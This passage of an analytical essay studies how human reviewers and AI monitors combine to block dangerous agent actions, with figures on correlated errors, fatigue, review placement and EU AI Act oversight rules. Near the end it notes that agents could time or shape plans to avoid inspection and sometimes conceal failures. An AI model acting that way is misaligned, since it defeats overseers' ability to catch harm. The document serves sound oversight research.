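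The comparison can't establish that the help caused these changes, because Shi and colleagues ran each condition as a separate study with different people, and their records don't show that they assigned people at random. Some of the help was also poor. On the web-search questions, the models in the comparison could search the web but the assistants couldn't, and accuracy fell by 26.3 points when people saw Sonnet's candidates. On Liar's Bench, when Sonnet preferred a wrong answer but also listed the right one, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time. They didn't know which answer Sonnet preferred, so its reasons may have misled them.

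Experiments by Jain and colleagues suggest that the form of help matters. They compared ten separate groups of people, using sentences on which the AI was unsure. People who saw the AI's verdict together with its evidence and reasoning did worse than unaided people on sentences the AI had got wrong. People who saw only its search results and quoted evidence, without its verdict, did better than unaided people on sentences the AI had got right (79.3% against 71.3%) and no worse on those it had got wrong (64.0% against 61.5%).

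Combining people's judgments with the AI's by the same confidence rule gave 89.3% accuracy when people didn't see the evidence and 91.3% when they did. Some of this increase may have come from practice, since people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round with more experienced people, the evidence no longer helped, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

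### Replacing the person with a second AI

A second AI model would usually be cheaper than a person, but it may make the same mistakes as the monitor. Shi and colleagues measured this overlap as a correlation, which is 0 when two judges' errors are unrelated and 1 when they make errors on exactly the same items. The correlation was 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini, and 0.41 between people and a model.

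Low correlation alone doesn't make a reviewer useful, because a coin flip's errors would be uncorrelated with Sonnet's. But people and Gemini were almost equally accurate on the test items, at 64.6% and 64.9%, which makes the comparison fairer. People were right on 37% of the items Sonnet got wrong, compared with 24% for Gemini. If we again treat the questions as having two answers, a disagreement from either was about equally strong evidence that Sonnet was wrong. The committees therefore added more information than Gemini did, though each of their answers required three people.

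Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for how often two judges both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The same formula gives the share of dangerous actions that two checks both miss. Suppose the monitor misses 20%. A second AI that also misses 20%, and whose misses have a correlation of 0.60 with the monitor's, would leave 13.6% missed by both. A person with the same miss rate and a correlation of 0.41 would leave 10.6%. But if the person misses 40%, the figure rises to 16.0%, so the second AI would catch more even though its errors are more like the monitor's. A full comparison would also count the harmless actions each reviewer blocks.

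Choosing a model from another developer may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models from five families by reading signals of truth or falsehood from their internal activity. With one method, pairing models from different families rather than the same family lowered the correlation between the two models from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The rate varied from 0.5% to 29% between pairs, so an organisation should test the pair it plans to use.

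Shared errors may also become more common as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

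Adding more AI judges soon adds little, for the same reason. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By a standard formula, n judges with average correlation ρ are worth n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes, so these nine were worth about 2.2. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only about 2.6.

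*SynthAVE* (2026) applies the same formula to 21 AI judges of product labels and also gets about 2.6 votes. Its panel did better than any single judge, whereas in Kohli's study the best single judge matched or beat the panel.

Kohli reports 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes for human annotators, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models on the same three datasets. But the "correct" answer was the majority view of 100 people, so a mistake that most people share would not count as an error. This probably makes people look more independent than they are.

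### Expert reviewers of scientific papers

Most people in these studies were not specialists in what they judged. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, compared three AI models with the expert reviewers of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms. They judged 60.0% of the criticisms from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to be correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% of those from each paper's best human reviewer. GPT-5.2's criticisms were less often correct (86.2% against 92.3%), but the correct ones were more often significant. The models could make at most five criticisms per paper, while human reviews averaged nine, so the human score may include more minor points.

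The AI reviewers repeated one another more than the human reviewers did. When the study paired each criticism in one review with each criticism in another review of the same paper, 21% of pairs from two AI models made the same point, compared with 3% of pairs from two people. Part of this difference comes from the length of the reviews. Two identical lists of four criticisms would match on 25% of pairs, and two identical lists of nine would match on only 11%. Relative to those maximums, the AI reviews still overlapped much more than the human reviews.

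The AI reviewers also made criticisms that no human reviewer had raised. These were 26% of the AI criticisms, and the scientists judged 82% of them correct. But the three AI models together missed 41% of the human criticisms that the scientists had rated correct, significant and well supported. Three AI reviewers would therefore have been a poor replacement for the human panel, even though the best of them wrote better criticisms on average. The study did not test whether the missed criticisms would have changed an editor's decision on a paper.

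The scientists complained most often that the AI reviews ignored a field's norms. In one case, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for giving too little detail to reproduce its analysis. A scientist who knew the field explained that CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, keeps that information internally and does not expect authors to release it.

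## How can adding a human make decisions worse if information never hurts?

The theorem that information never hurts applies to an ideal user, who weighs the monitor's output and the reviewer's verdict correctly and then takes the best action. A sign-off rule instead gives the decision to the reviewer, who may weigh the two badly or ignore one of them.

Take the running example's monitor, with its 90% catch rate, and reviewer, with a 50% catch rate, and assume that their mistakes are independent. At a cost ratio of 100, the loss depends heavily on who decides:

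| Who decides | Loss per action |
|---|---|
| An ideal rule that uses both verdicts | 0.158 |
| The monitor alone | 0.199 |
| A reviewer who ignores the monitor and has the last word | 0.510 |

The reviewer in the last row knows as much as the one in the first, but does harm by releasing flagged actions. Out of 100,000 actions, this reviewer correctly releases 9,801 harmless ones but also releases 450 dangerous ones, which adds a net 0.352 to the loss per action. The reviewer also rejects some actions that the monitor passed, which lowers the loss by 0.041, the added value calculated earlier. Overall, the loss per action rises by 0.311.

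At a cost ratio of 10, the same behaviour does almost no harm. The loss is 0.060, compared with 0.056 for the ideal rule and 0.100 for the best use of the monitor alone.

Most reviewers see the monitor's verdict, and few ignore it completely. They can still use it badly, and researchers have modelled three ways this happens.

### Counting the same evidence twice

A reviewer may treat the monitor's verdict as new evidence when it is based on things the reviewer has already noticed. Economists call this *correlation neglect*. The copier described earlier, who repeats the monitor's verdict two times in three and reverses it otherwise, shows how this can do harm. When the monitor passes an action and the copier rejects it, the probability of danger is 20%. Someone who believed that the two made independent mistakes would put it at 27%. At a cost ratio of 3, the threshold for blocking is 25%,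 so this person would block all 250 such actions, out of 1,500 in total, when they should allow them. The loss would rise from 600 units to 650.

Amin and colleagues study the same mistake with numerical estimates, using their model of judges who average cues. Suppose that a reviewer and a monitor have 30 cues each, and that their shared prior knowledge is worth another 30. Either judge alone then has an expected loss (squared error, in suitable units) of 0.500. The table shows the loss when the reviewer combines the two estimates.

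| Cues that both have | Ideal reviewer | Reviewer who neglects the overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 15 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| 20 | 0.455 | 0.481 |
| 27 | 0.487 | 0.533 |
| 30 | 0.500 | 0.556 |

With 27 shared cues, the monitor has three cues that the reviewer lacks. An ideal reviewer could use those three to reduce the loss by 0.013. But a reviewer who neglects the overlap counts the shared cues twice, which gives them too much weight relative to the new cues and to what everyone knew beforehand. This double counting adds 0.046 to the loss, so the reviewer does worse with the monitor's estimate than without it.

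The harm also depends on how good the monitor is. Suppose the reviewer already has two thirds of the monitor's cues. If the monitor has fewer than 20 cues, its advice makes the reviewer worse. Between 20 and about 33, the advised reviewer does better than either judge alone. Above 33, the monitor alone does better than the advised reviewer. So as monitors improve, a reviewer who keeps double-counting will eventually make decisions worse by having the last word, which would never happen with an ideal reviewer.

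Amin and colleagues argue that better AI alone won't reduce the overlap. A system that collects more cues from the same pool picks up new and familiar ones in roughly constant proportions, so the overlap changes only if the system gets a different kind of information or people change what they look at. AI help can also increase the overlap. For example, people who saw an AI's candidate answers began to share its mistakes.

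The evidence that people neglect correlation comes mainly from laboratory and financial decisions. Amin and colleagues also cite a 2023 study of radiologists, in which AI predictions made some diagnoses worse. They leave measuring overlap in real settings to future work, so nobody can yet say where a particular monitor and reviewer fall in the table.

### Advice that stops people from checking

The theorem also assumes that the user's other information stays the same. In practice, people can choose how hard to look for more information, and advice may affect that choice. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) models a person who receives AI advice, decides how much more information to gather, and then acts. Only that person bears the effort of gathering it.

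In their main example, a doctor decides whether to treat patients of three types. Not treating always has a payoff of 0.

| Patient | Share of patients | Payoff from treating |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 30% | 1 |
| Treatment would be harmful | 60% | −3 |
| Severe | 10% | 3 |

Without AI, the doctor investigates before deciding, and the decisions have an average payoff of 0.364. Subtracting 0.244 for the effort of investigating leaves the doctor with 0.120. If an AI identifies every severe patient without error, the doctor treats those patients, for an average payoff of 0.300. Treatment would harm two thirds of the others, and the doctor no longer finds it worth the effort to look for the remaining third, so none of the others get treatment. The decisions are 17.6% worse than without the AI, although the doctor is better off, with 0.300 instead of 0.120.

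The doctor reasons correctly here. The harm arises because the doctor makes the effort but the patients bear the consequences. A pipeline could have the same structure. Blocking a command would correspond to treating a patient, and destructive, unauthorised and harmless commands would correspond to severe patients, low-risk patients and patients whom treatment would harm. If a monitor caught every destructive command, a reviewer might stop looking for unauthorised ones.

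More informative advice can therefore lower the quality of decisions. Suppose the AI in this example gives its advice for only some patients. As that share rises from zero to 100%, the advice becomes more informative in Blackwell's sense, but the average payoff falls steadily from 0.364 to 0.300. If the AI then reveals the exact type of some patients, the payoff rises, returning to 0.364 when about 21% of patients' types are revealed and reaching 0.600 when all are. Chen and colleagues prove that whenever some form of advice does harm, there is a way to make advice progressively more informative so that the payoff first falls and then rises.

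This doesn't contradict Blackwell's theorem, which compares signals by the payoff of the person using them. The advice raises the doctor's own payoff after subtracting effort. An organisation that pays for its reviewers' time should also count the saved effort as a benefit, though it may be small compared with the harm from a missed danger.

Chen and colleagues also prove that this harm can't occur with only two states, for any actions and payoffs and a broad class of effort costs. If the only question is how likely an action is to be dangerous, advice can move the reviewer's estimate up or down, but it can't draw attention from one kind of danger to another. The running example therefore can't show the effect. Even with more states, the effect can be small. In a second example, advice draws attention from three high-stakes categories to a routine one, and the payoff falls by only 0.6%.

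### Giving the AI too little weight

People may also rely too heavily on their own judgement. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) measured this in a fact-checking experiment. Participants recruited online judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. About 65% of the statements were true. Participants could search the web and earned more for accurate answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could not search the web, supplied a calibrated probability that each statement was true.

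In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and always saw the AI's probability. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have scored by copying the AI. But they did better than the AI on some statements and worse on others. When the AI's probability was 50%, people were right about 62% of the time, so their own research helped. When it was 24%, they were right about 73% of the time, less than the 76% they would have scored by copying the AI.

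An ideal user would never do worse than the AI at any of its stated probabilities, because they could always copy it. These participants did worse whenever the AI's probability was below 33% or above 69%. An organisation could check its own reviewers the same way.

In the second stage, about 2,000 new participants worked under five different policies. The table adds the AI's score on its own.

| Policy | Accuracy |
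|---|---|
| People decide everything without seeing the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three probability levels | 72.5% |
| The AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| The AI decides when confident, and people decide the rest without seeing its probability | 74.7% |
| The AI decides when confident, and people decide the rest and see its probability | 74.9% |

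Agarwal and colleagues had predicted that the last policy would be best. It leaves statements to the AI when the AI's probability is below 33% or above 69%, and gives people the rest. Showing people the probability for the statements they judged made no significant difference (p = 0.44). Nearly all the gain came from deciding who should judge which statements. If people must make every decision, though, showing them the AI's probability helps considerably.

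People's judgements did contain useful information. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that a statistical rule using both the AI's probability and people's answers would be right 75.3% of the time, two points more than the AI alone. When people combined the two themselves, they averaged 73.3% over both stages, no better than the AI alone.

The main cause was participants' overconfidence in what they had found themselves. When they said that a statement was certainly false, it was true 29% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting participants' underuse of the AI's probability would raise it by only 0.1. In the 2023 study, by contrast, radiologists trusted the AI too little but were not overconfident. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities better but be more suspicious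 of outside advice. If so, training that helps one group of reviewers may do little for another.

People in the experiment also put in less effort when they saw the AI's probability. They used outside sources for 63.0% of statements, compared with 69.4% for people who didn't see it, and spent 44.6 seconds on each statement instead of 48.3. Effort fell most when the AI was confident. This had a small effect overall on what people learned, but it lowered the accuracy of their own evidence by an estimated 2.7 points on statements the AI rated as probably false. The drop in effort may be larger in other settings. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2022 study of recruiters in which more precise AI advice reduced effort by nearly 40%.

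The policy can't be applied unchanged to dangerous actions, because it treats both kinds of error as equally bad. If one kind were much worse than the other, the AI should decide a different set of cases. The participants were also amateurs checking facts that anyone could look up.

### Fatigue and lost skill

The three mechanisms so far concern single cases, but a reviewer's judgement may also get worse over many cases. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". It is a position paper that reviews others' research, with no new measurements. The evidence for its three main claims varies in strength.

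The first claim is that people who must approve a long stream of requests stop reading them carefully, which the paper calls *approval fatigue*. Mitchell and colleagues rely largely on users' own accounts and company statements, but the test on dangerous commands measured a similar decline in catch rates over a session.

The second claim is that people lose the skills they need to judge an agent's work when they stop doing that work themselves. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983, because the better a system works, the less prepared its operators are for the rare failure. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies of lower vigilance and weaker skills among people who use automation, and early evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model. None of these results shows how much worse a reviewer becomes at spotting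 a dangerous command.

The third claim is that developers may train agents on users' approvals. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour confident summaries that discourage scrutiny. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a possible feedback loop but don't document a case of it.

Experience may change both how people supervise agents and how closely they look. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes data from Anthropic suggesting that experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt agents more often. Someone who no longer reads each request may still be monitoring the agent's overall progress.

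How much harm a tired reviewer can do depends on what the reviewer is allowed to do. In the running example, at a cost ratio of 100, a reviewer who can override the monitor and approves everything raises the loss from 0.199 to 1.000, because every dangerous action goes ahead. If the reviewer can only add rejections, the loss stays at 0.199, and the organisation wastes only the reviewer's time.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that fatigue can also make a pipeline less safe when more actions are reviewed. A reviewer who has already approved 300 routine actions may approve a malicious one that a reviewer with five requests would catch. This is consistent with the theorem, which assumes that looking has no downside, because here each review makes later ones worse. At a cost ratio of 10, for example, only the 10,800 flagged actions in every 100,000 are worth reviewing. If reviewing all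 100,000 cut the reviewer's catch rate from 50% to 10%, the added value would fall from 0.044 per action to 0.008.

### What hundreds of experiments show

The broadest evidence that people and AI can do worse together comes from two reviews by the same team. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations above people alone, but 0.23 below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

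People and AI together did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was the better of the two, and better than either alone by 0.46 when people were better. One study in the review shows both patterns with similar instructions and screens. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and people with AI 69%. In identifying birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and people with AI 90%.

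People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems in that review. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI. This fits the three mechanisms, but the averages can't show which of them was involved.

The first review covered mostly older kinds of AI, and its average may already have been out of date. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the review's results from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect. The newer review, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers only generative AI, and its results are no better. Its authors used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35, or by 0.20 without the outliers.

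An automated review can make mistakes. A second AI system from another company rechecked 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the initial screening decisions and 83% of the decisions on full papers, and it found no wrong numbers among the results. This check was small, as were the team's own.

Both reviews set their benchmark after the experiment by taking the better of the human's and the AI's scores, so chance makes it slightly too high. When the AI is better, as monitors increasingly are, the benchmark is the monitor alone, and the first review found its largest losses in these cases. But most of these experiments measured accuracy, speed or quality, not the harm from rare errors. A reviewer could lower average accuracy and still be worth having at a high cost ratio, or raise it and still increase harm.

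### Can better design prevent the harm?

A common reply is that these experiments tested poor ways of combining people and AI. The first review had only three experiments that split a task between people and AI, too few to show an effect. In the newer review, combinations that divided the work did better than others (p = 0.031), but the studies differed in many other ways. The fact-checking experiment is stronger evidence because the same people worked under every policy in random order. Leaving confident cases to the AI raised accuracy from 72.3% to 74.9%.

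Another proposal is to let people learn when the AI is right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the 74 papers in the first review. Participants typically judged about 30 cases in one session, with no practice. Only 10 of the papers included *outcome feedback*, which is telling people the right answer after each case.

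With feedback, people and AI together outperformed the better of the two alone by 0.12 standard deviations. Without it, they did worse by 0.17. When the AI also explained its answers, the gain with feedback was 0.30 and the loss without it was 0.31. However, only 24 results combined feedback with explanations, and both gains are uncertain enough that the true effects could be zero or negative. None of the experiments varied only the feedback, so Berger and colleagues call for experiments that do.

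Feedback may not be enough to correct reviewers' overconfidence. Participants in the fact-checking experiment saw the correct answer after every statement and still trusted themselves too much. Feedback is also hard to give in a real pipeline, though planting cases with known answers could provide some.

A pipeline can also use a statistical rule, instead of the person, to combine the evidence. Berger and colleagues note that gains from this are well documented when the judgements are independent. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses for about 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined people and AI systems were more accurate than either alone, because the two made different mistakes.

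Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers record their own view before they see the AI's. They also suggest breaks, rotating tasks and regular practice without AI, though they acknowledge early evidence that users dislike systems that reduce overreliance. Recording a view first protects the reviewer's independence, but adding the reviewer can still make decisions worse if that view is final, as with the reviewer who raised the loss to 0.510 at a cost ratio of 100.

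Letting the same reviewer reject actions the monitor passed, but not lift the monitor's blocks, would match the ideal rule if the reviewer's and monitor's mistakes were independent. It also limits the harm if their mistakes overlap. Even if the reviewer caught none of the monitor's misses and all the reviewer's false alarms fell on actions the monitor had passed, the loss would rise only from 0.199 to 0.209.

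## Where should human review go, and what else is it for?

An organisation must choose which actions a person reviews and what effect that person's verdict has. The table compares five arrangements using the running example, in which 1% of 100,000 actions are dangerous. The monitor catches 90% of dangerous actions and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, while the reviewer catches 50% and wrongly flags 1%. Their mistakes are independent. The gains are measured against the best use of the monitor alone, before subtracting the cost of reviews. One unit is the loss from one needless block.

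| Arrangement | Errors the person can correct | Signals behind the final decision | Gain at cost ratio 10 | Gain at cost ratio 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything, and let the reviewer decide | misses and false alarms | the reviewer's only | 4,010 | −31,090 |
| Review only flagged actions, and allow the rest | false alarms | both for flagged actions, the monitor's for the rest | 4,401 | −35,199 |
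| Review only passed actions, and block the rest | misses | both for passed actions, the monitor's for the rest | −1,291 | 4,109 |
| Review a random 1%, and let the reviewer decide those | both kinds, within the sample | the reviewer's for the sample, the monitor's for the rest | 40 | −311 |
| Let a fixed rule combine two independent verdicts | both kinds, where the joint evidence justifies it | both | 4,401 | 4,109 |

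Reviewing everything gives the reviewer the most to correct, but it discards the monitor's verdict. That is harmless only at cost ratios between 17.8 and 21.8, where the decision should follow the reviewer's verdict regardless of the monitor's.

If people review only flagged actions, the pipeline blocks an action only when both the monitor and the reviewer object. Hsu and colleagues describe a similar setup in which an agent closes low-scoring alerts about suspicious trades itself and sends certain others to a person. Anthropic also selects transcripts for human review from those its monitors flag. Pistillo and colleagues report that the monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and that people read about one in 2,000 of them.

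If people review only the actions the monitor has passed, the pipeline blocks an action when either the monitor or the reviewer rejects it. A Claude Code user who leaves auto mode on but checks high-stakes changes by hand does something close to this.

Reviewing a random sample corrects very little, but it can reveal both kinds of monitor error. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) recommends choosing some audits at random so that trends are meaningful, and calculates how many audits are needed to find at least one failure. In the running example, one passed action in 892 is dangerous. An auditor who recognised every miss would need to review about 2,700 passed actions for a 95% chance of finding one. The reviewer, who recognises half, would need to review about 5,300 and would also reject about 53 harmless actions.

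Reviewing only flagged actions already applies the best fixed rule at a cost ratio of 10, and reviewing only passed actions applies it at 100. An organisation that knows its cost ratio therefore doesn't need two verdicts on every action.

### When review stops paying

Reviewing a flagged action is worth 0.41 units at a cost ratio of 10, and reviewing a passed action is worth 0.046 units at a cost ratio of 100. If a needless block wastes ten minutes of someone's time, reviewing the flagged action can take up to about four minutes before it loses more than it gains, and reviewing the passed action can take up to about 28 seconds.

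For any cost ratio c between 17.8 and 891, reviewing the 89,200 passed actions prevents 50c units of harm and needlessly blocks 891 harmless actions, so each review is worth

(50c − 891) / 89,200.

Above 891, the pipeline should block every action by default, and the reviewer's job is to release the harmless ones. Review is worthwhile in the ranges where its value exceeds its cost.

| Cost of one review | Flagged actions worth reviewing at ratios | Passed actions worth reviewing at ratios |
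|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 to 21.8 | 17.8 to 1,764 |
| 0.05 | 1.4 to 20.6 | 107 to 1,675 |
| 0.10 | 2.6 to 19.4 | 196 to 1,586 |
| 0.40 | 9.8 to 12.2 | 731 to 1,051 |
| 0.50 | none | none |

When a review costs 0.10 units, reviewing isn't worthwhile at cost ratios between 19.4 and 196. In that range, flagged actions are too dangerous for a reviewer's approval to make releasing them worthwhile, and passed actions are so rarely dangerous that reviewing them costs more than it saves. Raising the cost ratio from 10 to 100 therefore makes this reviewer not worth using, but at 200 the reviewer is worth using again.

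Counting all the harm an action might do can overstate the value of reviewing it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a simple model in which an organisation reviews everything if the expected harm from an unreviewed action exceeds the cost of a review, and otherwise reviews nothing. At a cost ratio of 100, a passed action carries 0.112 units of expected harm, so under this model the organisation would review all 89,200 passed actions at a cost of 0.10 each. But the reviewer catches only half of the dangerous actions and blocks some harmless ones, so reviewing them all would produce a net loss of 4,811 units.

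The same work also covers errors that spread through later unreviewed actions. Reviewing some of the actions can then be best even when the expected harm from one action is less than the cost of reviewing it. In the model's example, when that harm is a third of the review cost, it is best to review about a fifth of actions. The running example omits this spread, so it undervalues review where one bad action corrupts many later ones.

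The reviewer's skill also affects how much review a pipeline needs. *READY or Not* (2026) calculates how many of an AI agent's cases people must handle to reach a reliability target. Lowering the assumed success rate of human review from 90% to 80% raised the average share of cases needing review by 23 percentage points, to 76.3%. At the lower rate, 311 of 496 policies sent every case to a person. The agent's accuracy can be a poor guide to how much review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points to two systems in the READY tests whose accuracy differed by 0.3 points. To reach the same target, one needed people to review 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%.

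### Getting more from each review

Mitchell and colleagues recommend recording the reviewer's verdict before showing them the monitor's. This can preserve much of a review's value. For example, if seeing the monitor's pass leads the reviewer to approve a random half of the actions they would otherwise have rejected, the review's added value falls from 4,109 to 2,055 units at a cost ratio of 100.

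The case for hiding the monitor's verdict from the reviewer depends on who makes the final decision. In Shi's study, people with AI help corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes, but in Agarwal's, people who had to make every decision did better when they saw the AI's probability. If a fixed rule combines the verdicts, the reviewer doesn't need to see the monitor's verdict. If the reviewer decides, the pipeline can record the reviewer's first verdict, show the monitor's output, and then let the reviewer revise.

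Hiding the monitor's verdict isn't enough if reviewers receive only flagged actions, because they then know that the monitor flagged each one. Mixing in an equal number of passed actions would hide the verdict, but at a cost ratio of 10 it would halve the value per review to 0.20 units. A smaller share of passed actions would hide the verdict less well, but would still serve as a random audit for harmful actions the monitor missed.

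Reviews can also be more useful if the reviewer has information that the monitor lacks. Rereading the same transcript may add little. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent and were confident while missing silent defects. They had run generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a particular fault. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a study in which people engaged more with checking when it took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more obvious. It also warns that nearly all its evidence on human oversight predates agents that work through long tasks.

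Most information that fits on a reviewer's screen, such as the one-sentence scope statements that Yang and colleagues tested, could also go to the monitor, usually at lower cost. A person is most useful for supplying information the monitor can't obtain, such as what the user meant or what a colleague says on the phone. This conflicts with another of Mitchell and colleagues' recommendations, that the overseer shouldn't benefit from an approval, because the user who knows what they meant also wants the task finished. An organisation could have the user state the scope and someone else review actions against it.

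Reserving review for cases near the decision threshold helps most when reviews are scarce. In the X-ray experiment by Shah and colleagues, at a cost ratio of 1, this approach gained 2.1 times as much as random choice when 5% of images were reviewed, but only 1.4 times when half were. In tests on peer review, *When Should Humans Step In?* found that choosing aspects of a paper for human review by importance alone, or by how much people and the AI disagreed, worked substantially worse than also considering what the AI's assessment left uncertain.

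However, review near the threshold misses the monitor's confident mistakes, such as the 39 unsafe robot tasks that Sonnet got wrong five times out of five. Shah and colleagues add that if the payoffs are wrong or disputed, the method can remove review from whole groups of people, so an organisation should check which groups lose it. Both problems are reasons to keep some random review as well.

The threshold also depends on the stakes of each action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends setting review points by an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. At a cost ratio of 500, reviewing a passed action is worth 0.27 units, almost six times as much as at 100. A single pipeline might therefore have people review flagged actions when they are easy to undo, and passed actions when they aren't. Irreversible actions have to be reviewed before the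 agent takes them because, as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out, an agent that asks afterwards is only notifying someone.

### What the calculation leaves out

All of these figures assume that review doesn't change how often dangerous actions occur. It might, if whoever controls the agent expects to be caught. Suppose an attacker gains 1 unit from a dangerous action that gets through and loses 19 if the reviewer catches it. If the organisation reviews a random share a of actions and the reviewer catches half of the dangerous ones, the attack stops being worthwhile when

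0.5a × 19 > 1 − 0.5a,

which means when a exceeds 10%. If deterrence halved the number of dangerous actions in the running example, the monitor-only loss at a cost ratio of 100 would fall by 4,950 units. That is more than the reviewer adds by catching misses.

Review could also lead agents to hide bad behaviour. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent that can predict what people won't inspect could choose plans, explanations or timing that avoid detection. A predictable rule for selecting cases would make this easier, which is another reason to select some cases at random. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that agents sometimes conceal failures, but don't measure how agents respond to different review rules, so an organisation can't yet reliably estimate how much review deters bad behaviour.

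Reviews can also supply labels for improving the monitor. At a cost ratio of 100, halving the monitor's misses without adding false alarms would save 5,000 units per 100,000 actions, again more than the reviewer adds. Only reviews of passed actions can provide examples of misses, but 891 of the 941 passed actions the reviewer rejects are harmless, so someone must check the labels before they are used for training. *PinSieve* (2026) describes a system for judging content quality that sorts the misses found in its audits by cause. A badly set score, a failure to perceive the content and an ambiguous policy each need a different repair.

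Preserving human skill is a weaker reason for sign-off than it may seem. Someone who approves an agent's commands isn't doing the work themselves, so sign-off can't replace the regular practice without AI that Mitchell and colleagues recommend. Reid and colleagues suggest reserving some decisions for people, both to preserve skill and to supply training data.

People affected by a decision may also have a right to contest it. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts some fully automated decisions and sometimes entitles people to human intervention and a chance to challenge the result. An appeal can add facts that neither the monitor nor the first reviewer had. But appeals mostly correct needless blocks, because a user who got a dangerous action approved has little reason to complain. A fair hearing may matter to people even when it doesn't change the decision, which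 the cost ratio leaves out.

An organisation may also need someone to be accountable for a decision. A signature records who accepted the risk, but it adds no information if the signer had no time to examine the case. The person named as responsible should have authority and evidence, which a rushed approval step may not provide.

### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers systems that the law classes as high-risk, such as certain systems used in recruitment, credit scoring and medical devices. A coding agent isn't high-risk merely because its commands can do damage. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. Oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. As appropriate, the people assigned to it must be able to:

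- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system and bring it to a safe halt.

These rules do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed them, partly because of delays in preparing technical standards. Under the official text on EUR-Lex, Article 14 applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market by the relevant date generally come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, though those intended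 for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the same two start dates and reports that only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems had appeared.

Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve every output. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) interprets it as requiring that a person be able to override the system, not merely be present. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that sending every agent action to a reviewer would satisfy the letter of the article but defeat its purpose. Even the power to override may be hard to provide, because the article presupposes a degree of control that, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), is difficult to establish over AI agents in practice.

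If the monitor is part of a high-risk system, somebody may need the power to override its output, which may seem to conflict with a rule that stops reviewers from lifting the monitor's blocks. Article 14 doesn't explicitly require every reviewer to have this power, so one plausible design would feed reviewers' routine verdicts into a fixed rule and let a separate, trained overseer reverse the result. Regulators and courts haven't settled whether this design would comply.

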